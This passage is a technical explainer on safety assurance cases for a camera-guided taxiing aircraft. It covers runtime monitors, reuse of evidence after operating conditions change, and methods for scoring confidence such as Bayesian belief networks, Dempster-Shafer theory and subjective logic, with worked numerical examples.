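| The aircraft is within 2 metres of the line | 30% probability that it is outside | The claim about lateral offset fails | Slow down or stop |
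| The taxiway is dry | Water on the surface | The top-level claim does not cover this run | Hand over to a pilot |
| Crews keep to the permitted offsets | Logs show wider offsets in good weather | The hazard analysis is out of date | Review before further runs |

The first three rows need a response within seconds, so a computer must be able to evaluate the relevant part of the case. That part could be a probability or a logical condition, and some methods update belief and uncertainty separately. The response in the last row can wait for people. Asaadi and colleagues recommend changing the written argument only at well-defined points between missions, since its main purpose is to convince human readers.

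Each monitor also needs its own claim, supported by evidence of how often it misses a problem. Otherwise the case only shifts doubt from the network to the monitor. Asaadi and colleagues accept that this applies to their model and propose applying their own method to it, but they leave the reliability of its software to future work.

MoDALAS, a framework from Michigan State University, applies the idea to deciding when to use a learned component. While the system is running, it consults goal models, which break down the system's goals into smaller ones. Langford, Chan and colleagues say in *MoDALAS* that this gives people more confidence that learned components operate only in contexts comparable to those validated at design time. For the taxiing aircraft, the goal of knowing the cross-track error might have two solutions, the camera network and satellite positioning. If the light left the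 tested range, the system could switch to satellite positioning, or stop if neither was suitable. The restriction is only as good as the definition of "comparable", which is hard to write down for camera images.

Asaadi and colleagues built a display of the assurance measure into the system for the crew who monitor its safety, and refined it using feedback from their industry partners. The published accuracy figures all come from the simulator, so they don't show how often the alarm would be wrong on a real runway.

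### When the operating domain changes

A monitor can detect that the aircraft has left the conditions of its tests. Engineers must then decide how much of the old evidence still counts. If only the mix of conditions has changed, the cell-based sum gives a quick answer. Suppose the aircraft moves to an airport where clear daylight, low sun and shadows make up 60%, 25% and 15% of frames. The estimated error rate rises from 0.84% to

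0.60 × 0.05% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% ≈ 2.0%.

Snow would need a new cell, for which the old data provide no error rate.

A record of failure-free runs is harder to convert. Developers often either keep all of it or throw it all away. Zhao and colleagues propose something in between, based on the assessor's confidence φ that the new domain is no worse than the old one. Suppose the aircraft has completed *a* failure-free runs on taxiway A and *b* on taxiway B. The lowest possible confidence in the claim for B is *X* / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*), where

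*X* = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(*a* + *b*)

*Y* = (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^(*a* + *b*)

*Z* = (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)^*b*.

*X* represents the possibility that the aircraft meets the target on both taxiways, *Y* that it is slightly too dangerous on both, and *Z* that it is practically perfect on A but slightly too dangerous on B. Runs on A reduce *Y* but leave *Z* unchanged. The formula applies when φ + θ is greater than 1, with the lowest possible failure rate taken as zero.

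With the 90% prior and the 755,000 runs that were enough for taxiway A, the formula gives these results for B:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further failure-free runs needed on B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 206,000 |
| 80% | 1.9 million |

A doubt of just 1% requires 206,000 runs. With 80% confidence, B needs more than twice as many runs as A did, which seems absurd given that A's record is favourable evidence. This happens because the assessor had a direct 90% belief about A, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse. An extremely long record on A can even increase the number of runs needed on B, because *X* slowly shrinks while *Z* stays the same.

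Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, avoid part of this problem by also giving the new domain a direct prior. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less.

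That exchange rate is only a rough guide. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a minimum confidence of 84.4%. But their constraints also allow an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. Confidence in that case is 82.7%, so the true minimum can be no higher.

A retrained network raises the same question as a new taxiway, and Zhao and colleagues apply their formula to both. It is harder to justify 99% confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the old one than to justify the same confidence about a similar taxiway with better weather. They warn that a trend of improvement over many versions does not show that the latest update was an improvement. Similar test scores would not show that the new version is no worse either, as Fremont and colleagues demonstrated with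 two retrained networks. Without a better argument, a developer has little reason to expect the old network's record to save much testing of the new one.

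## Scoring confidence with probabilities

Failure-free runs can support a claim about a failure rate, but most claims in the taxiing case are not about failure rates. For example, no number of runs can settle whether the controller contains unreachable code or whether the list of hazards is complete. An assessor can still estimate the probability that each of these claims is true, and a scoring method combines the estimates into one figure for the top-level claim.

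Bloomfield and Rushby published a method for scoring confidence in Assurance 2.0 cases in December 2025. It treats confidence as a subjective probability, the assessor's own estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. The assessor scores the evidence and then works up the argument one step at a time. The formula for each step depends on how the subclaims support the larger claim, and the assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in the step's sideclaim. Once reviewers have judged the arguments sound, the scores help to compare them, find weak spots and decide how much assurance effort a less critical system needs.

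### Scoring the evidence

The score of a useful claim starts from its probability given the measured claim, rather than from Good's measure. After a pass in the difficult taxiing test, that probability was 99% for an assessor who started at 50%. If the same assessor is 90% confident in the sideclaim that the test images represent the operating domain, the score is

0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89.

An assessor who started at 10% would reach only 0.83 with the same test and the same sideclaim.

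Steps higher up can include a third factor, for doubt about the inference. This factor is 1 unless the assessor has a reason to lower it. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the subclaim scores 0.80, the sideclaim 0.90 and the inference 0.95, so the larger claim scores 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684. Multiplying assumes that the truth of the sideclaim does not affect confidence in the subclaim, which is usually reasonable. For instance, whether testers reached a coverage target does not depend on whether they measured it on the right version of the code.

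Assumptions have no evidence below them, so experts directly estimate the probability that each one is true. The assessor can ignore residual doubts that reviewers have accepted as negligible, or score each one by the probability that it will have no effect.

### Seven ways to combine three scores

Suppose a step has three subclaims, with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The corresponding doubts are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby give seven formulas for combining them.

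| Formula | How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All needed, each building on the last | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Average | Separate parts of equal weight | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
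| Weighted average | Separate parts of unequal weight | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| Containment | Same claim, fully overlapping support | Largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Diversity | Same claim, independent support | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

With the same three judgements, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on the formula. Choosing the wrong formula can therefore cause a far larger error than misjudging one score by a few points.

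The top three rows suit a claim that needs every subclaim, such as "the network, the controller and the steering gear all work". Doubt is greatest if no two of these subclaims are ever false together, because the three doubts then simply add up to 0.45. This gives the sum of doubts. In general, if *n* claims have confidence *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the probability that all of them are true is at least

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1),

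or zero if that is negative. Mathematicians call this a Fréchet bound, and ScenicProver uses it to combine contracts. If the subclaims are independent, the product is exact. The conditional chain replaces the second and third scores with conditional ones. Here 0.89 is the confidence in the controller if the network works, and 0.95 is the confidence in the steering gear if both work. The chain gives a higher result than the product because in this example the subclaims tend to be true together. But no relationship between them can lift the result above 0.80, the score of the weakest subclaim. That is the upper Fréchet bound.

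The two averages apply when the subclaims cover separate parts of the problem, as in the earlier table of weather conditions. They follow from the law of total probability, so the parts must not overlap and must together cover the whole problem. In an example with two hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby divide the risk into three parts: 60% comes from one hazard alone, 30% from the other alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. For the taxiing aircraft, a wet surface under a low sun would belong in the third part. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the division is complete gives 89.6%.

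The last two formulas apply when several kinds of evidence support one claim. For example, testing, static analysis and code review might each support the claim that the controller has no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area, and each kind of evidence as ruling out part of it. Doubt remains only in the part that none of them rules out. If the three kinds of evidence are independent, that part is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.003 of the whole. If analysis and review rule out only what testing has already ruled out, they add nothing, and the score stays at 0.90. That score is the lower Fréchet bound when any one piece of evidence would be enough, so it is the safe choice for an assessor who cannot show independence.

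In this picture, the argument is sound only if all its subclaims are true, yet its score can be higher than that of any subclaim. An assessor who confuses scoring with logic could apply the diversity formula to the network, the controller and the steering gear and get 0.997, even though the confidence that all three work cannot exceed 0.80.

The weighted average can cause a subtler version of the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it for arguments divided by component as well as by hazard or operating condition. That makes sense if each score is the share of a component's possible failures that the evidence has ruled out. But if the scores are the probabilities that three indispensable components work, the average of 0.865 is too high for the same reason as 0.997.

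### Why the product is no longer the default

In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby scored every step with several subclaims by multiplying the confidence in each subclaim, or by adding up the doubts when the subclaims might be related. They reasoned that every claim in a sound argument must be true. They now recommend neither method for general use, because both scores fall as the case grows. A case that rests on 100 claims, each with 99% confidence, scores 37% by the product and zero by the sum of doubts. The scores also barely depend on how the author arranges the claims, so readers learn little about the argument from them.

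In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, even a seven-component fragment of a safety case needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall under both formulas. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could reach such levels for claims about uncertain future events.

A low score can be correct, though. If a system needs 100 independent things to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the probability that all of them are true is about 37%. The mistake was to apply the same formula to steps where the subclaims support one another. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the product and the sum of doubts useful as warnings that part of a case needs a closer look, because both are sensitive to weak or numerous subclaims.

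The product is also still correct for some steps. One claim in the frontier AI study is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day (48% confidence).
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection (81%).
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds (56%).

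The second and third estimates already take the earlier stages as given, so the conditional chain is the same as the product:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22.

The sum of doubts would give zero. The diversity formula would give 96%, which wrongly assumes that prompt removal could make up for failing to detect an attack. The taxiing aircraft's emergency stop has the same structure, because the monitor has to detect the danger, its command has to reach the brakes, and the brakes have to work.

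### Independence and weak sideclaims

The diversity formula offers the largest gain, so it is the most tempting one to misuse. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give

1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%.

The step needs a sideclaim that the two methods are different enough to count as independent. If the assessor is 90% confident in the sideclaim, the score falls to 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%. This is lower than the score from testing alone, so adding the second method makes the case look worse.

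The drop is partly an effect of the multiplication, which gives no credit at all when the sideclaim is false. If the only problem is that the two methods overlap, the containment formula says that 95% confidence remains. Weighting the two possibilities gives

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 99.1%.

Multiplication is better if a false sideclaim would invalidate all the evidence, for example because both tools examined the wrong version of the code. An author can avoid the ambiguity by writing separate sideclaims for independence and for the conditions both methods rely on.

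High confidence in the sideclaim does not help if it is misplaced. The diversity formula gives 74% for two subclaims at 49% each, but the true figure could be anywhere between 49% and 98%, depending on how much they overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is more room for this kind of error when confidence is low. That is correct in percentage points, but relative to the remaining doubt, the error can be larger when confidence is high. In the 49% example, the real doubt could be twice what the formula gives (51% instead of 26%). With three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, it could be 33 times as much (10% instead of 0.3%).

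### Modelling shared doubts with a Bayesian belief network

When subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain statements with arrows that show which depend on which. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of truth values of the statements it directly depends on. When someone sets one statement to true or false, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the others.

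Their example is about testing ordinary software. A test oracle is whatever decides whether the software's output is correct. Engineers derive both the software and the oracle from the specification, so one mistake there can produce faulty software and an oracle that approves of it. The network has these inputs:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The system is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, otherwise 50% |
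| Reviewers rate the specification as highly testable | 95% if it is correct, otherwise 20% |
| The oracle is correct, given a correct specification | 99% if highly testable, otherwise 70% |
| The oracle is correct, given a wrong specification | 2% if highly testable, otherwise 1% |
| A correct system passes its tests | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| An incorrect system passes its tests | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

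Bloomfield and Rushby then compare testing every system with testing only those whose specification is highly testable. They report these results:

| | No check on the specification | Only highly testable specifications |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| A system that passes is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| A system that fails is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

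The check helps because it targets the shared cause. Only 1% of all specifications are wrong, but among incorrect systems the share is

(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%.

Requiring high testability cuts the chance that an incorrect system meets a bad oracle from about 35% to 10%, since reviewers seldom rate a wrong specification highly. Scoring the same argument step by step with the averaging formula hides most of this improvement, because adding support for the oracle then raises confidence only from 96% to 98%.

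The inputs are invented. Rushby (2015) published the same tables and results ten years earlier, in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, and described the numbers as "plucked from the air". One of the printed inputs also does not match the results. If an incorrect system passes 30% of the time with a bad oracle, as printed, the check reduces acceptance of incorrect systems from 13.7% to 7.6%, or by about 6 percentage points. The published reduction of about 20 points, from 33% to 13%, requires a pass rate of about 86%.

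For a learned component, the higher figure may be closer to the truth. Suppose the developers of the taxiing network measured the camera's position on the wing wrongly, so every label places the aircraft half a metre too far left. They use the same labelling procedure for the training and test images. The network learns the error, and its wrong answers count as correct because they match the test labels. A belief network for this case would need arrows from the labelling procedure to both the taxiing network and the test result.

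Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their network from *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007), which studies a case that combines testing with formal verification. A wrong specification could undermine both, because engineers verify the software against it and derive the test oracle from it. In a fairly plausible example, adding successful verification to failure-free testing cut the doubt to a third. If the two were independent, verification that justified 90% confidence on its own would have cut the doubt to a tenth.

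Littlewood and Wright also found that successful verification can sometimes lower confidence. An invented example shows one way this could happen. After testing, an assessor is 90% sure that the specification is right. If it is right, the software has a 99% chance of being safe; if it is wrong, 50%. Overall confidence that the software is safe is 94.1%. A right specification would be complicated, so engineers would prove safe software correct against it only half the time, and would never prove unsafe software correct. A wrong specification would leave out the difficult cases, so a proof against it would always succeed. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 10% to 18%, and confidence in the software drops to 90.8%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

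An assurance argument does not record these dependencies, so software cannot extract them from it, and drawing a belief network takes human insight. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use belief networks only for the steps that need them and the simpler formulas elsewhere.

### Noisy-AND and noisy-OR

The tables in a belief network grow quickly with the number of premises. A conclusion with ten true-or-false premises needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. In 2012 Hobbs and Lloyd proposed representing the whole assurance argument as a belief network and calculating each table from a few inputs. Diemert and Weber (2026) report in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that the user has to supply a degree of belief in each piece of evidence and three kinds of setting for each step.

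- **Combinator:** noisy-AND if the conclusion needs its premises together, noisy-OR if any of them can support it.
- **Leakage, *k*:** for noisy-AND, the chance that the conclusion is false even if every premise is true. For noisy-OR, the chance that it is true even if every premise is false.
- **Link weight, *w*:** how much one premise matters. For noisy-AND, it is the loss of belief if only that premise is false. For noisy-OR, it is the gain if only that premise is true.

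For noisy-AND, the probability of the conclusion is (1 − *k*) times the (1 − *w*) of each false premise. For noisy-OR, it is 1 minus the product of (1 − *k*) and the (1 − *w*) of each true premise.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reproduce part of an example about a product's safety manual. The conclusion is that the information needed to develop applications is available. It has three premises, and the leakage is zero. The published table of probabilities implies these weights:

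| The manual defines | Belief | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development constraints | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The product's scope | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The system's safe state | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the premises are independent, averaging over all eight combinations is the same as multiplying (1 − weight × doubt) for each premise:

(1 − 0.6 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.8 × 0) ≈ 0.81.

An ordinary AND would give 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.64. The noisy version gives a higher result because it allows the conclusion to be true even when the manual is incomplete.

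Two of the seven formulas above are special cases of this method. With zero leakage and all the weights at 1, noisy-AND becomes the product and noisy-OR becomes the diversity formula. An author could raise the noisy-AND score without collecting any new evidence by lowering the weights. For subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, with zero leakage, the score is 0.612 when all three weights are 1, 0.79 when they are 0.5, and 0.96 when they are 0.1.

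Weights below 1 do have a legitimate use. If the taxiing network is less accurate than claimed, the aircraft may still stay on the taxiway because the backup catches the errors. But using such weights requires estimating how likely the top claim is when one of its premises is false. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) consider these estimates difficult at best and usually impossible to make reliably. They instead calculate a lower limit on belief that counts only the situations where all the premises are true. In the safety manual example that limit is 0.64, so the other 0.17 all comes from situations where the manual is incomplete.

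Nešić and colleagues add that if a conclusion can be true without one of its premises, the argument has more premises than it needs. This rule is too strict for a system with backups, but it suggests a better way to write the claim. The case's author could claim that either the network is accurate or the backup catches its errors, instead of claiming that the network is accurate and giving that claim a low weight. The backup would then need its own evidence.

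### Where the numbers come from

Graydon and Holloway point out that Hobbs and Lloyd do not explain how to obtain the weights and leakage. A large case needs many of them. Diemert and Weber modelled an argument with about 350 nodes, a typical size among six published cases. A user would have to make up to 971 decisions. With software that fills in default values for four out of five steps, the user would make 480 decisions on average, which would take about 14 hours.

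These hours are rough because Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition, allowing five minutes to judge a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each setting. At those rates, the user would spend 11 of the 14 hours on the evidence and less than three on setting how the claims combine. That seems far too little for settings that can move a score from 0.61 to 0.96. The defaults save time by giving every premise in a step the same weight, but somebody should still defend that judgement.

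The frontier AI study instead got its inputs from language models. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes structured estimates, but replaced the experts with models. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the models' reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. However, repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

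BlackBerry QNX has used belief networks on a real product, an operating system certified for safety-related uses, including in cars. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016, each both as a GSN version for external auditors and as a belief network to convince its own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors.

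For its 2018 certification, QNX dropped the belief network and used eliminative argumentation without numbers. The new case revealed more than 20 problems that the earlier ones had missed. For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. They had always said yes when asked whether they followed this process. When the safety engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when it was *not* followed, some programmers said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change.

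QNX could have asked that question while still using belief networks, so its experience does not show that the calculations were at fault. A belief network could have included the doubt about the code checks only after somebody had raised it. Hobbs was still exploring ways to add numbers to the new approach, but warned that rough inputs such as "about 60%" can produce a falsely precise output like 78.73662772635%.

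## Scoring that separates ignorance from disbelief

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Suppose the taxiing aircraft has crossed the runway intersection 100 times and stayed on the taxiway 50 times. An assessor would reasonably give the next crossing a 0.5 chance of success. Another assessor, with no results from the intersection, might also choose 0.5 because neither outcome seems more likely. The first assessor has good grounds for rejecting the system, whereas the second should ask for tests.

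A distribution over all possible success rates would distinguish the two cases, and the Bayesian methods for failure-free runs use such distributions. But most formulas for scoring an argument assign only one number to each claim. Diemert (2026) notes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that a single probability cannot fully express "I don't know". Several scoring methods therefore record ignorance separately from disbelief.

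### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. The assessor divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possible answers. For a claim, these sets are "true", "false" and "true or false", and weight on the last represents ignorance.

In an invented example, an assessor reads a report on the taxiing network and gives 0.6 to "the estimates are accurate enough", 0.1 to "they are not" and 0.3 to "don't know". Belief in the claim is the weight given to it, 0.6. Its plausibility is the weight that does not count against it, 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The probability of the claim lies between the two. With no evidence, belief would be 0 and plausibility 1, while a large amount of balanced evidence would put both near 0.5.

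Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. A second report gives 0.5 to "true" and 0.5 to "don't know". The assessor multiplies each weight in the first report by each weight in the second and notes which answer both allow.

| | Second report: true (0.5) | Second report: don't know (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First report: true (0.6) | True: 0.30 | True: 0.30 |
| First report: false (0.1) | Contradiction: 0.05 | False: 0.05 |
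| First report: don't know (0.3) | True: 0.15 | Don't know: 0.15 |

The rule discards the contradictory weight *K*, here 0.05, and divides the remaining weights by 1 − *K*. This gives 0.79 for "true", 0.05 for "false" and 0.16 for "don't know".

### Strongly conflicting evidence

Discarding the contradiction gives strange results when *K* is large. Lotfi Zadeh showed this in 1979 with an example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. The same thing happens if two investigators look into why an aircraft left the taxiway. One gives 99% to a shadow and 1% to the steering gear. The other gives 99% to worn paint and 1% to the steering gear. Dempster's rule then assigns 100% to the steering gear, because it is the only cause that neither investigator has ruled out.

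The rule is consistent with the investigators' reports, since each gave no weight to the other's main explanation. But people rarely mean to rule out an explanation completely. The table compares the usual remedies.

| Method | Shadow | Worn paint | Steering gear | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Move 10% of each investigator's weight to "don't know" first | 47% | 47% | 1% | 5% |
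| Average the two reports | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Move the contradiction to "don't know" | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The last remedy is a simple form of what Klein (2017) calls conflict redistribution. It is the most cautious, but it discards the investigators' agreement that the steering gear was probably fine. The first remedy keeps that agreement, though somebody has to justify the 10%.

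A claim in an assurance case is either true or false, so no third answer can win in this way, but conflict causes a different problem. If one report gives 0.9 to "true", another gives 0.9 to "false", and both leave 0.1 uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives 47% to each answer and 5% to "don't know". This looks like the result of plentiful, balanced evidence. The assessor should therefore also check *K*, which is 0.81 here. With so much conflict, it would be better to find out whether the reports cover different network builds or different lighting conditions before relying on the combined result.

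### A decision and a confidence for each item

*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) applies Dempster-Shafer theory to assurance cases. For each piece of evidence, the assessor chooses a decision on a five-level scale from "rejectable" to "fully acceptable", and a confidence in that decision on a second five-level scale. The method forbids some pairs, such as calling a claim fully acceptable with no confidence in that decision.

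The assessor also has to set how strongly each premise bears on the conclusion, in both directions. The direct strength applies if the premise is true, and the reverse strength applies if it is false. With a single premise, the theory gives

belief in the conclusion = belief in the premise × direct strength

disbelief in the conclusion = disbelief in the premise × reverse strength,

and the remainder is uncertainty. Suppose the premise is that the image tests were sound, with belief 0.8, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.1. With a direct strength of 0.9 and a reverse strength of 0.2, the claim that the network is accurate gets belief 0.72, disbelief 0.02 and uncertainty 0.26. A low reverse strength makes sense for test evidence, because a badly run test does not show that the network is bad.

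When a conclusion has several premises, the assessor also chooses whether it needs all of them, needs any one of them, or gains some support from each and more from all together. *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* explains that the method states these relationships in logic because otherwise nothing would justify choosing one propagation formula over another.

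The output for the top-level claim is again a decision and a confidence, so a reader can distinguish a system that looks acceptable on thin evidence from one studied thoroughly.

The weak point is translating words into numbers. Diemert describes a survey by Cyra and Górski, who first applied the theory to assurance arguments. They found that the steps on such scales are uneven, with a different gap between "high" and "very high" confidence than between "very high" and "for sure". *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* describes the numbers as often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their method that uses ordered levels instead of numbers.

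The approach can also help before any evidence exists. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a template for arguing that a learned model is robust. The template offers several ways to support a claim, and estimating the uncertainty in each helps the developer choose between them at the start of a project.

### Subjective logic

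Subjective logic also divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a way to calculate all three from counts. With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it, an opinion consists of

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

*W* sets how much evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a true-or-false claim. The assessor also supplies a base rate, which is the probability to assume without evidence and is usually 0.5. The expected probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty.

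| Taxi runs | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 98 successes | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The first two rows show the opinions of the two assessors from the intersection, which are very different but have the same expected probability. The last two rows differ mostly in uncertainty, since neither set of runs contains a failure.

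If the 8 runs and the 98 runs are independent, the assessor can combine them by cumulative fusion. For opinions with beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂ and uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, the fused belief is

(*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂) = (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20) / 0.216 ≈ 0.981,

and the uncertainty is about 0.019. This is the same as starting again with 106 successes, since 106/108 ≈ 0.981.

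These figures depend on *W*. With *W* = 10, eight successes would give a belief of only 0.44. After 300 runs without a dangerous error, the formula gives a belief of 0.993, which describes how often runs succeed, not the probability that the network meets a stated failure limit. If all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the network fails in at most one run in 100 would be about 95%. For a limit of one in a million, it would be 0.03%. Using 0.993 as the confidence in either claim would overstate it, slightly for the first and greatly for the second.

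### A score for the whole argument

In their May 2026 paper, Herd and colleagues extend subjective logic to every part of an argument. Each claim, piece of evidence and assumption gets an opinion, and each link gets an operation that combines opinions.

For a support link, the assessor also gives one opinion about the conclusion assuming the premise is true and another assuming it is false. Conditional deduction combines these with the opinion about the premise to produce an opinion about the conclusion. The two added opinions therefore express doubt about the step itself, separately from doubt about the premise, much like a sideclaim.

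Assumptions similarly add conditions to claims. In the taxiing case, "the aircraft stays on the taxiway" becomes "the aircraft stays on the taxiway, given that the camera and steering gear work". The author can carry this condition to the top of the case, or remove it by combining the claim with an opinion about the assumption. After removing it, the author must not apply the same assumption again higher up.

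Herd and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining several items that support one claim. Fusion combines sources that address the same claim, while logical combination joins different claims when the conclusion needs all of them or any one of them. The table applies each operation to the opinions from 8 and 98 successes.

| Relationship | Operation | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
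|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim, independent sources | Cumulative fusion | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Same claim, dependent sources | Averaging fusion | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Different claims, both needed | Multiplication | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Different claims, either enough | Co-multiplication | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.999 |

The third row is correct, even though belief in both claims together (0.85) is higher than belief in the weaker one (0.80). The operation multiplies the expected probabilities correctly (0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89). Two claims with base rates of 0.5 have a joint base rate of 0.25, so the remaining uncertainty contributes less to the expected probability, and the operation makes up the difference by moving some uncertainty into belief. Expected probabilities are therefore safer to compare than beliefs when claims have different base rates.

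### The worked assessment

Herd and colleagues demonstrate their method on a small argument with three pieces of evidence. The top claim, G1, needs both G2 and G3. G4 and G5 are two sources of support for G2, but G5 has no evidence. G3 needs only one of two alternative safety measures, G6 or G7.

For every step, they assume belief of 0.95 and uncertainty of 0.05 in the conclusion if the premise is true, and total disbelief in the conclusion if the premise is false. They then compare perfect evidence with mixed evidence, where the opinions (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) are (0.9, 0, 0.1) for the evidence behind G4, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for G6 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for G7.

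| Claim | With perfect evidence | With mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G4 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| G5 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| G6 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| G7 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| G2 | (0.91, 0, 0.09) | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| G3 | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| G1 | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

With no evidence, G1 is completely uncertain, whereas many single-number methods would need an arbitrary starting value. Perfect evidence gives a belief of only 0.86, because every step adds some doubt.

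The missing evidence for G5 has no effect on the top-level score, because fusing an opinion with complete uncertainty leaves the opinion unchanged. That is reasonable if G5 is only extra support for G2. But if G2 needs both G4 and G5, multiplying their opinions would give a belief of about 0.29 in the pair instead of 0.86. An author who picks the wrong relationship can therefore hide a gap from a reader who sees only the top-level opinion.

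The assumption of total disbelief when the premise is false is more questionable. If the assessor's disbelief in the evidence is 0.3, G7 gets a disbelief of 0.30. But if that evidence were a flawed test report, G7 would only lack support. Herd and colleagues call their choice conservative, and it does lower the score, but it also turns ignorance into disbelief, which the method is meant to prevent. An assessor could avoid this by assuming complete uncertainty instead, at least for test evidence.

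The 0.74 for G1 is based on treating the argument's one assumption as certain. Herd and colleagues also try an opinion of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the assumption. If the claim fails whenever the assumption does, belief in G1 would fall to about 0.6 × 0.74 ≈ 0.44. They label a third case "full uncertainty", but its values of (0, 1, 0) mean total disbelief.

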